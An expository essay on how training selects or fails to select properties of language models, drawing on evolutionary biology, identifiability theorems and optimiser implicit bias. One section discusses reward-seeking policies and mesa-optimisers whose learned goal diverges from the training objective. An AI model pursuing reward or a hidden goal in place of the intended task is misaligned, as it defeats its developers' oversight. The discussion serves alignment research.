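# Whether language models can have properties that training did not select for

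## What it means for training to select a property

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside the network to improve a score. The score measures only how well the network predicts the next token and, later in training, how people or automatic checks rate its answers. The finished model has many other properties, such as habits of style, characteristic errors, and internal states that track facts about the world. Training favoured some of these because they improved the score, but others may have arisen for reasons unrelated to the score.

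Researchers argue about this because some people cite "it was only trained to predict text" as a reason to deny that language models have beliefs, a model of the world, or any access to their own workings. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train these systems on tokens "from start to finish", any beliefs they had would be about how tokens correlate. Developers also do not normally train a model to predict its own outputs, and *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the question of whether introspection can arise without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a limited, functional form of introspection, while the essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* doubts that the mechanisms for it are plausible.

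Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two kinds of argument that use a model's training history to deny it mental states. Some hold that if next-token prediction explains the output, there is no need to attribute beliefs to the model. Others hold that the history rules mental states out. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, for example, argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot rest on "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer the first argument by pointing out that next-token prediction is a very general description that covers many narrower tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a small exercise in logic. They add that the training explanation can't be used to predict what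 a model will output, since any output would fit it. They make one exception, conceding that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why a model reports experiences, and that this explanation competes with the hypothesis that the model is conscious.

The argument was still current in August 2026, when *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* replied that next-token prediction does not explain in advance why three differently trained models should diverge on the same measure.

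Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that the objective does not measure a property, that training did not favour the property, and that the model lacks it. People who argue that models are "only trained to predict text" usually start from the first claim and simply assert the third.

### How training changes a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from each input. A feature is a quantity that someone can read from the activations, usually along a direction. If h is the list of activations at one layer and the direction v is a list of the same length, the feature's value is the dot product v·h.

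To find v, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, on many examples with known answers, such as the latitude of the city named in each prompt. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the network encodes the information. To test whether the network also uses it, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) did this with simple stories whose characters hold false or partial beliefs. It used a series of interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another, to trace how the models track who believes what. It found that the models retrieve this information by a recurring mechanism much like following a pointer in a computer program.

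The score in pretraining is the next-token loss. For a text of T tokens and a network with weights θ it is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

which is the average surprise at the tokens that actually came next. A token to which the network gave probability 0.25 adds about 1.39 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Grammar, geography and truth appear nowhere in the formula.

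Pretraining runs this procedure over an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set of texts, typically example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers that someone has compared, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a person, a second model or an automatic check gives each one a reward R. The simplest update is θ ← θ + ηR∇log p(answer | prompt ; θ), which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

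"Only trained to predict text" is an imprecise description of any chatbot on the market. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares the later stages of training to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play. These stages change the standard of correctness from matching an existing text to pleasing a rater or passing a test. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that human feedback merely fixes which completion counts as correct, which is true of the output format but leaves out this change in the standard.

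### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have worked on a similar confusion for decades. Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984) draws a useful distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, using a child's toy that Luque describes in *From Toys to Games* (2016). The toy has several levels with holes in them, wide at the top and narrow at the bottom. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the lowest level, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. There has been selection *of* green balls, because they reached the bottom, but selection *for* smallness only, because size let them through and a small red ball would have fallen too.

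Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that when two traits always occur together, the survivors alone can't show which one selection favoured. This is true, but with the toy we can also inspect the holes and see that they sort by width. Similarly, a list of what a trained network contains can't show what training selected for. Finding that out requires examining the mechanism or changing the conditions.

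Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, attacked the habit of splitting an organism into traits and inventing a useful purpose for each. Their example was the spandrel, the roughly triangular space left where arches meet. Its decoration can be so fine that the building seems designed around it, yet anyone who builds arches gets spandrels. Rich structure is therefore poor evidence of function. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives the example of heart sounds. The "lub-dub" has intricate structure and predicts physical exertion quite well, so it could be mistaken for an important part of how the heart works. A successful probe on a language model can be misread in the same way.

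A by-product can still be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* presents a model of human evolution in which direct selection acts on the number of mature ovarian follicles, and large brains evolve as a by-product, or spandrel. In the model, brain size still helps fitness early on and becomes slightly harmful later.

*Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced the term "exaptation" for useful traits that selection did not build for their present use. Darwin had already noticed an example. The unfused joints in a young mammal's skull ease its passage through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which only need to get out of an egg, have the same joints. Feathers may have begun as insulation, then helped in catching insects, then served flight. Gould and Vrba objected that biologists used "adaptation" both for a trait's history and for its current usefulness, and so kept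 inferring one from the other. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, these ideas were controversial at first but are now textbook biology.

If deleting a feature from a language model lowers its performance, that shows the model currently uses the feature, but not how the feature originated.

### Four classes of property

Sorting the properties of a language model takes four terms.

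A property is *targeted* if the loss or reward measures it directly. One example is giving high probability to the token that actually came next. An agreeable tone becomes targeted if developers reward it, so the same habit can be untargeted after pretraining and targeted later. Reading the objective, including the instructions to human raters, is enough to tell whether a property is targeted.

An *instrumentally selected* property is one that the objective never measures but that training builds or keeps because it lowers the loss. Tracking what a story's characters believe is a good candidate, since it helps in predicting what they will say and do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) take seriously the hypothesis that models track which sentences are true, because doing so is useful in so many contexts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) lists other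 candidates, including the board representation in Othello-GPT, a small network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and the representations of space and time in Meta's Llama 2 models. Such representations can be brittle, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites failures when researchers perturb the structure of a task, but a brittle representation can still help with prediction. If a property appears just as strongly in a model trained on data where it cannot help, its usefulness was not the cause and it does not belong in this class.

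A *by-product* comes from weight updates made for some other reason and does not itself lower the loss. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues note that early and small language models often did the same. The likely explanation is that training on the real Bible passage strengthened a link from arks and animals to "two", and that this link also produces "two" when the question names Moses. Searching the training text could overturn this explanation. If the corpus contained the trick question followed by "two", then giving that answer lowered the loss directly and the error was targeted.

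Other properties are *inherited*: they come from the starting weights, the architecture or the optimiser, and the loss does not remove them. For example, models have been notoriously bad at counting the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues trace the failure to how text is split into tokens. The word may reach the network as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no separate letters to count. Developers fix the token vocabulary before the first weight update, so it counts as part of the architecture. Retraining the same design on single characters would test the diagnosis. If the error persisted, it would need another explanation. A simpler check works for properties of the starting weights, since researchers can look for them in the untrained network.

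By-products and inherited properties together make up the *unselected* ones.

A by-product that later becomes useful is an exaptation, and whether it counts as selected depends on when it becomes useful. If it starts to help prediction while training is still running, later updates will preserve it, and it then counts as instrumentally selected. If users find a use for it after the weights are frozen, it remains a by-product. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give the example of WD-40, which people use to lubricate hinges, though its makers developed it to displace water and never reworked the basic product for lubrication.

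A property can also depend on the architecture without being inherited. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Rogers (2023), in *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, cites experiments in which this ability appeared in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but not in older recurrent networks. Even in transformers, it appeared only when the training data came in bursts of related items. The architecture made the ability possible, but training could still select for it where it improved prediction on bursty data.

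### Does gradient descent select anything?

All this vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology, but gradient descent works differently from natural selection. Sober's toy sorts existing balls without changing them, and Sober thought natural selection explains populations in the same way. His other example, which Luque also discusses, is a class that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not how Sam learned to read, which was through his father teaching him over many evenings. Gradient descent resembles the father's teaching because each update changes the same network.

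The causal half of Sober's distinction still applies when the process is gradient descent. Suppose a weight w in an earlier layer affects a feature f in a later one. By the chain rule, the part of w's gradient that passes through f is (∂L/∂f)(∂f/∂w). If the layers after f don't use it, then ∂L/∂f is zero, and so is this part of the gradient. The weight may still change because it also affects other features that the output depends on, and f then changes along with them. This is selection of f without selection for f, and it doesn't require a population. Shared weights play the role that the accidental pairing of green with small played in the toy. However, the derivative describes only one step of training. If a feature lowered the loss early in training but later fell out of use, the derivative at the end would be zero and wouldn't show the feature's earlier effect.

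Grzankowski, Downes and Forber see a closer similarity between learning and evolution. In a simple reinforcement learner, each response has a weight, success raises the weight, and the learner picks responses in proportion to their weights. If the weights are read as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness, the same model describes natural selection. This correspondence relies on every response having its own weight. In a language model, each weight contributes to countless responses, which is what makes by-products possible. Literal sorting does happen among whole models, when a developer trains several candidates and releases the one with the best test results.

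The effect of reward on a model's goals is more sharply disputed. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training on reward does not by default produce a system that seeks reward. One reason to think so is that, in the update rule given earlier, R multiplies the change to the weights, and the network need never receive it as an input. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they already helped produce the action. Turner adds an argument similar to Sober's. Suppose the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward is then equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so we cannot predict what the agent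 will pursue just from knowing that we selected for reward. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness but produced people who use contraception.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, the policy "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to score better than "try to complete the task", and gradient descent can be expected to favour what scores better. In his view, a policy's lower loss is a strong initial reason to expect that policy, however complicated the search is. He also doubted the evidence from humans, arguing that brains are not purely reinforcement learners and that people do have a fairly strong desire for thriving grandchildren.

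Both arguments have a point, but under different conditions. Turner's objection holds where reward and task completion coincide in every training episode, because a policy that anticipates the reward and one that honestly attempts the task earn the same score, so the reward favours neither. But real reward signals contain mistakes, and each mistake lets a policy that anticipates the reward earn more than an honest attempt at the task. How much this pressure changes the model depends on whether small steps from the current weights lead to such a policy. In a 2023 note, Turner restricted the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment, and admitted to not having analysed reinforcement learning that begins from a pretrained language model. Developers make chatbots that way, so the essay is better as a criticism of the lazy inference that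 training on reward produces a reward-seeking model than as a forecast about chatbots.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had earlier considered a network that itself searches through possible plans for those that score well by some internal criterion. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective that training uses. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the two criteria would favour different actions, and an agent with the wrong criterion would pursue it competently. In terms of the four classes, the ability to search would be instrumentally selected, but something other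 than the reward would determine whether the agent sought doors or redness. The argument shows that goals *can* differ from the objective, but it rests on theory rather than on trained examples, and Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" that would not bear intense scrutiny.

### What people mean by "emergent"

Many papers would describe untargeted properties as emergent, and the word causes trouble. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found four uses of it in research on language models:

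- a property the model shows although nobody explicitly trained for it
- a property the model learned from its pretraining data, which is close to the opposite
- a property absent in smaller models and present in larger ones
- a property that appears with scale suddenly and at a size nobody predicted

Only the first two usages have much to do with selection, since the others concern model size and what forecasters expected. A property that was "not explicitly trained for" is not targeted, but it could belong to any of the other three classes. "Learned from the data" suggests a targeted or instrumentally selected property, which Rogers and Luccioni would simply call learned. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), records another loose usage that covers everything that develops implicitly during next-token pretraining, which is nearly everything of interest in a pretrained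 model.

Complexity science uses "emergence" in a stricter sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says that emergence requires at least a simpler description that still predicts the system, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without following each molecule. The paper contrasts language models with quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure without any design, learning or selection for that property. Language models get their structure from a vast and complicated body of text, and Krakauer and colleagues think ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" describe most of the reported cases of emergence well enough.

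"Not trained for" can mean that the training data held nothing from which the model could have learned the property, or only that the developers did not know such data was there. ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves are emergent only in the second, weaker sense, because the web contains many chess games. Rogers and Luccioni found no evidence of emergence in the stronger sense, because nobody had a method for tracing a model's output back to its training text beyond near-exact matches. Their demand to check the data is reasonable but hard to meet for commercial models with secret corpora. It is much easier to meet in small experiments where the researchers generate every training example.

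Training can select for a property that does not appear in the training data. Othello-GPT's training data consisted of move sequences, with no picture of a board, but training could still select for keeping track of the board because doing so helps the model predict which moves are legal.

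## What the training loss leaves undetermined inside a network

A network can also carry information that does not help lower the loss, unlike Othello-GPT's record of the board. The training loss compares the network's outputs with targets, so the weights affect it only through those outputs. Two settings of the weights that give the same output on every training example therefore have the same training loss, even if their internal activations are completely different.

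### Three networks with zero loss

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose task is to output x₁. The inputs vary independently, each with mean zero and variance one, so x₂ is useless for the task. The network has two hidden units, h = W₁x, and its output is W₂h. The loss is squared error. All three of these networks output exactly x₁ on every input:

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden units | Sum of squared weights |
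|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [1, 0] | x₁ and 0 | 2 |
| B | [[1, 0], [0, 5]] | [1, 0] | x₁ and 5x₂ | 27 |
| C | [[1, 3], [0, 1]] | [1, −3] | x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ | 21 |

A probe can't find x₂ in A, because A's hidden units don't depend on it. In B and C, a linear probe recovers x₂ perfectly. B's output weight on the second unit is zero, so x₂ reaches the hidden layer but doesn't affect the output. In C, the first unit includes x₂, and the output weights cancel it: (x₁ + 3x₂) − 3x₂ = x₁.

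Intervening on C can also mislead. If a researcher sets C's second unit to zero, the output becomes x₁ + 3x₂, which is wrong, so the network appears to depend on x₂. But raising the input x₂ by 1 raises the first unit by 3 and the second by 1, which leaves the output unchanged. The second unit only cancels the 3x₂ in the first, and C would perform just as well if neither unit contained x₂.

Gradient descent on this loss will not change B or C, because the gradient of a squared error is the error multiplied by other factors, and here the error is zero on every example. Removing x₂ requires something else, usually weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step and so favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights. A has by far the smallest sum. In B, the weight of 5 has no effect on the output, so the loss does not counteract the decay. The decay can be slow: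 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the weight halves about every 23,000 steps.

### The full set of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for two-layer linear networks of this kind in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Some of these solutions are related by a symmetry. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁, and therefore the output, unchanged. Applying this change to network B with Q = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.2]] gives network C. No such Q turns B into A, because B's hidden layer holds two quantities while A's holds one, and an invertible matrix can't destroy information.

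Transformers have the same symmetry in their attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. A head's value and output matrices act only through their product, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that (W_O S)(S⁻¹W_V) = W_O W_V for any invertible S. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives a similar freedom for the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each position pays to the others. A linear probe can still read the same information after any of these changes, because it can undo an invertible change of coordinates. The freedom that matters for unselected information is the freedom to add or drop whole quantities, as between A and B.

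To describe that freedom, Braun and colleagues split the directions of the input space into three groups:

- relevant directions, which the target depends on (x₁ in the example)
- irrelevant directions, which vary in the training data but don't affect the target (x₂)
- unobserved directions, which never vary in the training data, such as a third input that is always zero

Every optimal first layer then has the form

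W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The term Q√S Vᵀ carries the relevant directions. S and V come from the best linear map between inputs and targets, and Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input. The matrix Γ₂ is arbitrary. Γ₁ is nearly arbitrary, but the hidden layer must have enough dimensions for the second layer to cancel any irrelevant input that gets mixed with the relevant input. For example, if the only hidden unit equals x₁ + 3x₂, no output weight can recover x₁.

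This allows some strange solutions. Braun and colleagues took a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy, and picked an optimal solution whose hidden vectors draw an elephant when plotted. The distances between those vectors follow the drawing, not the hierarchy. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted digit for any image in the training set. Preserving the predicted digits is a looser constraint than preserving the exact outputs, but even transformations that preserve the outputs exactly could scramble the similarities between hidden vectors.

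Producing the elephants required deliberate optimisation. When the same digit network underwent ordinary training from small starting weights, the similarities in its hidden layer followed the task. The elephants prove that arbitrary internal structure can exist without increasing the loss, but they are not evidence that training tends to produce it. Braun and colleagues' theorems do not address which solution a learning algorithm reaches.

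For language models, prompts that never occur in training are like unobserved directions. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave the models prompts that break the pattern, such as "abaa". Averaged over 20 runs, 43.7% of the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's. Two further models, which they trained with extra helpful or harmful examples, reached the same minimal test loss but completed such prompts very differently. In this setting, the loss doesn't determine a model's outputs on such prompts, let alone its internals.

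### What pushes useless information out

Braun and colleagues prove that the optimal solution with the smallest sum of squared weights contains no irrelevant or unobserved directions and is unique up to rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. In the example, that solution is A or a rotated A with x₁ spread over both units. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) had found the same narrowing in linear networks that learn to reproduce their input, where a penalty on squared weights reduces the symmetry from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections.

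Braun and colleagues call a hidden layer task-specific if the training data alone determine the similarities between its vectors. They asked which practical advantages would require a network to have such a layer.

Good performance on new data does not distinguish A, B and C, because they compute the same function on every possible input. Robustness to input noise doesn't distinguish them either, because the damage from noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is [1, 0] in all three.

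Noise in the weights has a different effect. Adding independent noise of small variance σ² to every weight raises the average squared error by about 3σ² in A, 28σ² in B and 31σ² in C. The error rises more in B because noise on its idle output weight lets 5x₂ through, and in C because its cancellation has to be exact. In general, the solutions that best withstand weight noise are all task-specific. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in digit networks to which they had added idle, rescaled or duplicated units without changing the outputs. Weight noise hurt these networks more than the originals, although it hurt those with duplicated units least because the noise in the duplicates partly averaged out.

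The training loss doesn't penalize useless information, but weight decay does, and real language models use weight decay, typically at a setting of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters at different settings. A setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key matrices (the number of independent directions in which they operate), while the usual 0.1 left them close to full rank. So in practice, the usual amount of weight decay is too weak to make attention resemble network A.

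Stronger decay also made it easier for linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles from the activations. A setting absent from the next-token loss can therefore change what a probe finds. This doesn't test whether decay removes useless information, because sentiment and topic both plausibly help with predicting text. Han and colleagues report a related effect on behaviour. One 1-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower pretraining loss with a decay of 0.1 than with 0.3 (2.609 against 2.621), but the 0.3 version did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

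Even under strong decay, a transformer almost never discards an input as completely as A discards x₂. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that for essentially all settings of the weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, so in principle those activations identify the entire prompt. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover anything the prompt contained, so "encoded" is only a meaningful description if the probe is simple.

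### Language models with identical outputs

Language models give a probability to every token in a large vocabulary, and this ties down their internals much more tightly than a single output does. Let f(x) be the model's final activations on the text x, a vector with d entries, and let g(y) be the vector that the model stores for token y. The model computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

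where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Now pick a reference token y₀ and take the log of a ratio of probabilities:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If another model, with vectors f̃ and g̃, gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and token, the log ratios must agree too. Choose d tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Let L be the matrix with these vectors as columns, and let L̃ be the matching matrix for the other model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ f̃(x). The same matrix therefore converts the other model's final activations into the first model's for every text.

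Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in 2021 for models that meet a "diversity" condition, which requires the activations and the difference vectors to each span all d dimensions. Lee and Kondor (2026) conclude in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that any linear probe on one model therefore has a counterpart on the other that gives every input the same score. The networks in the table fail the diversity condition because one output can't span two hidden dimensions. A real language model meets it easily because it has far more tokens than its last layer has dimensions.

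*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes the condition and also allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Let P_F be the projection onto the span of the activations and P_G the projection onto the span of the difference vectors. Let M be the image of P_F P_G, and N the orthogonal complement of the kernel of P_F P_G. The log ratios then depend only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of g(y) − g(y₀) in N. Two models have the same output distribution exactly when compatible invertible linear maps connect their M parts and their N parts. The output distribution doesn't constrain the part of f(x) outside M, which includes the 5x₂ in network B.

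The main theorem concerns a linear property of questions. A model represents a question q linearly on a subspace Γ if there is one matrix A_q and one vector a_q such that, for every text s,

P_Γ f(s followed by q) = P_Γ (A_q f(s) + a_q)

where P_Γ is the projection onto Γ. In words, a fixed linear rule predicts the relevant part of the activations after the question from the activations before it. For example, let q be "Is the text written in English?" and let Γ contain the difference between the vectors for "yes" and "no". If the property holds, a linear probe on the text alone can tell how the model would weigh "yes" against "no" if the question followed.

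Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same output distribution, on the corresponding subspace. This requires that Γ lie inside N and that the image of A_qᵀP_Γ, the part of the activations that the rule depends on, lie inside M. The diversity condition guarantees both, so when it holds, either all models with that distribution have the property or none do.

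This limits what the loss leaves open, because if two models predict identically, a probe of this kind can't succeed on one and fail on the other. But the guarantee covers only the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends it to earlier layers by adding an assumption about how far the later layers can stretch or compress distances. Without further assumptions, the guarantee can fail badly. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) notes that in networks made only of attention layers, one layer can make all the token vectors identical, and then nothing about the attention scores in later layers can be inferred from the outputs.

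Separately trained models also never match exactly. Marconato and colleagues note that the exponential in the formula gives every token some probability, whereas some sequences never occur in real text, so a model of this form can't reproduce the true distribution perfectly. They also note that plots of language-model activations tend to show more parallel structure than their theorem requires. They suspect that the architecture or the training algorithm also influences this structure, an effect called implicit bias.

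### Language models with nearly identical outputs

The standard measure of how far apart two predictive distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over texts of

Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of one model's distribution p′ from another's, p, equals the extra loss that p′ would incur on data generated by p. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when the two models' final activations are far from being linear transformations of each other.

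In two dimensions, the construction places the token vectors around a circle of radius ρ, and each text's activations point closer to the correct next token than to any other. The second model shuffles the tokens around the circle and moves each text's activations along with its correct token. Tokens that were neighbours are now far apart, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map can undo the change. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the correct token, so their predictions converge while their activations don't change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match never rose above 0.001.

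This is compatible with the all-or-none theorem because that theorem assumes the probabilities are exactly equal, even for very unlikely tokens. The derivation above used log ratios, which count an unlikely token as heavily as a likely one, whereas KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion, their log probabilities differ by 6.9, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence. Much of the last layer's geometry can depend on the probabilities of such tokens, which barely affect the loss.

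*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, bounds the difference between the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) centred on zero. If no token's probability falls below τ, the mean squared difference is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. A small difference in logits guarantees similar activations. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be no larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee similar activations at any divergence a real model could reach.

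The proof in the 2025 paper uses designed pairs of models, so it shows that models can differ internally with almost no effect on the loss, but not that training produces such models. The paper's main test on trained networks used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier repeatedly with a two-dimensional last layer. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. Training therefore produced the kind of shuffling used in the proof. The theorem doesn't cover this pair, because the divergence between the two networks was large, about 1.1, but the pair does show that equally good networks can organise their last layer differently. Two dimensions is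 an extreme case, and in separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more alike.

In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained "teacher" networks to recognise 33 classes of bird and to make attributes such as crest colour linearly readable from the last layer. They then trained "student" networks to match the teachers' class probabilities by minimising KL divergence. The students named the class correctly 93% of the time and the teachers 91%. A linear probe for the attributes was right 92% of the time on the teachers but 6% on the students; guessing would give about 3%. Students trained to match the teachers' logits instead kept most of this information, with probe accuracies of 72% and 75% for two versions of the method.

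The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teachers in KL divergence, so the other students had not minimised their own objective as far as they could have, which may explain some of their loss of attributes. These were also small image models, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models. Still, a linear probe could recover crest colour from the teachers, but almost none of it from students that answered just as accurately.

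## How the optimiser, the starting weights and the architecture fill the gap

Many solutions have the same loss, and the one a network ends up with depends on the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the random weights it starts from, and the architecture.

### Implicit bias in the simplest case

An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. Unlike weight decay, it is not a term that developers add to the objective.

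Suppose a classifier with two weights labels an input positive when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and its training data are a positive point, (2, 1), and a negative point, (−2, −1). Under an exponential loss, each point contributes exp(−(2w₁ + w₂)). Many directions of w classify both points correctly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and along any of them the loss falls towards zero as w gets longer. But every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (2, 1), so w turns towards that direction. This direction also has the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training point.

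The same thing happens on any data that a straight boundary through the origin can separate. As w grows, the points nearest the boundary contribute exponentially more to the gradient than the others, until they alone determine the direction in which w grows.

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the example, both weights then move by about the same amount, and w tends towards (1, 1). The classifiers found by gradient descent and Adam agree on the training data but give the new point (1, −1.5) opposite labels. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the general result for separable data: among solutions with a given margin, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Adam towards the one whose largest weight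 is as small as possible.

*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) extended this analysis to next-token prediction, where one context can have several correct continuations. "She is excellent at her role as a" may continue with "doctor" or "lawyer", but never with "run". The analysis covers an output layer trained on top of fixed context vectors, with enough dimensions to fit the data as closely as possible. For tokens that do occur, minimising the loss requires the differences between logits to equal the log-odds in the data. If "doctor" follows twice as often as "lawyer", its logit ends up higher by log 2, about 0.69.

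A token that never occurs after a context has an ideal probability of zero, which the model can only approach, so the weights keep growing. Many directions of growth would bring the loss down to its minimum, and gradient descent settles on the one that maximises a margin between the tokens that occur and those that don't. The optimiser therefore has the most influence over tokens so unlikely that they barely affect the loss. However, a real transformer learns its context vectors at the same time as these weights, and its loss stays well above the minimum that the theorem assumes it approaches.

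### Why concepts lie along straight lines

In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggests that the models represent gender as a direction. The next-token loss has no explicit term for such directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that the loss and the implicit bias of gradient descent together produce this structure.

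Language can be modelled as a set of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of them and leaves others open, and each full combination of concepts corresponds to one token. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

One half of the argument depends only on the objective. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts. With f(x) for the final activations and g(y) for token vectors, as before, this means f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)) equals f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) for every such context x. The two difference vectors must then be identical within the space those contexts span. Any optimiser that gets the probabilities right will produce this result. But the assumption is strict, since it holds if the concepts are statistically independent, and real concepts seldom are.

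The other half concerns contexts that settle the gender. A male context should push the probability of "queen" relative to "king" towards zero, and a female context should do the reverse. Learning the difference vector g(king) − g(queen) is therefore a two-class problem with an exponential loss, like the toy classifier's. Learning g(man) − g(woman) is the same problem, so gradient descent takes both vectors to the same maximum-margin direction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the angle between them shrinks to zero when the context vectors stay fixed. In their simulations, linear structure appeared even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random, which violates the assumption behind the first half.

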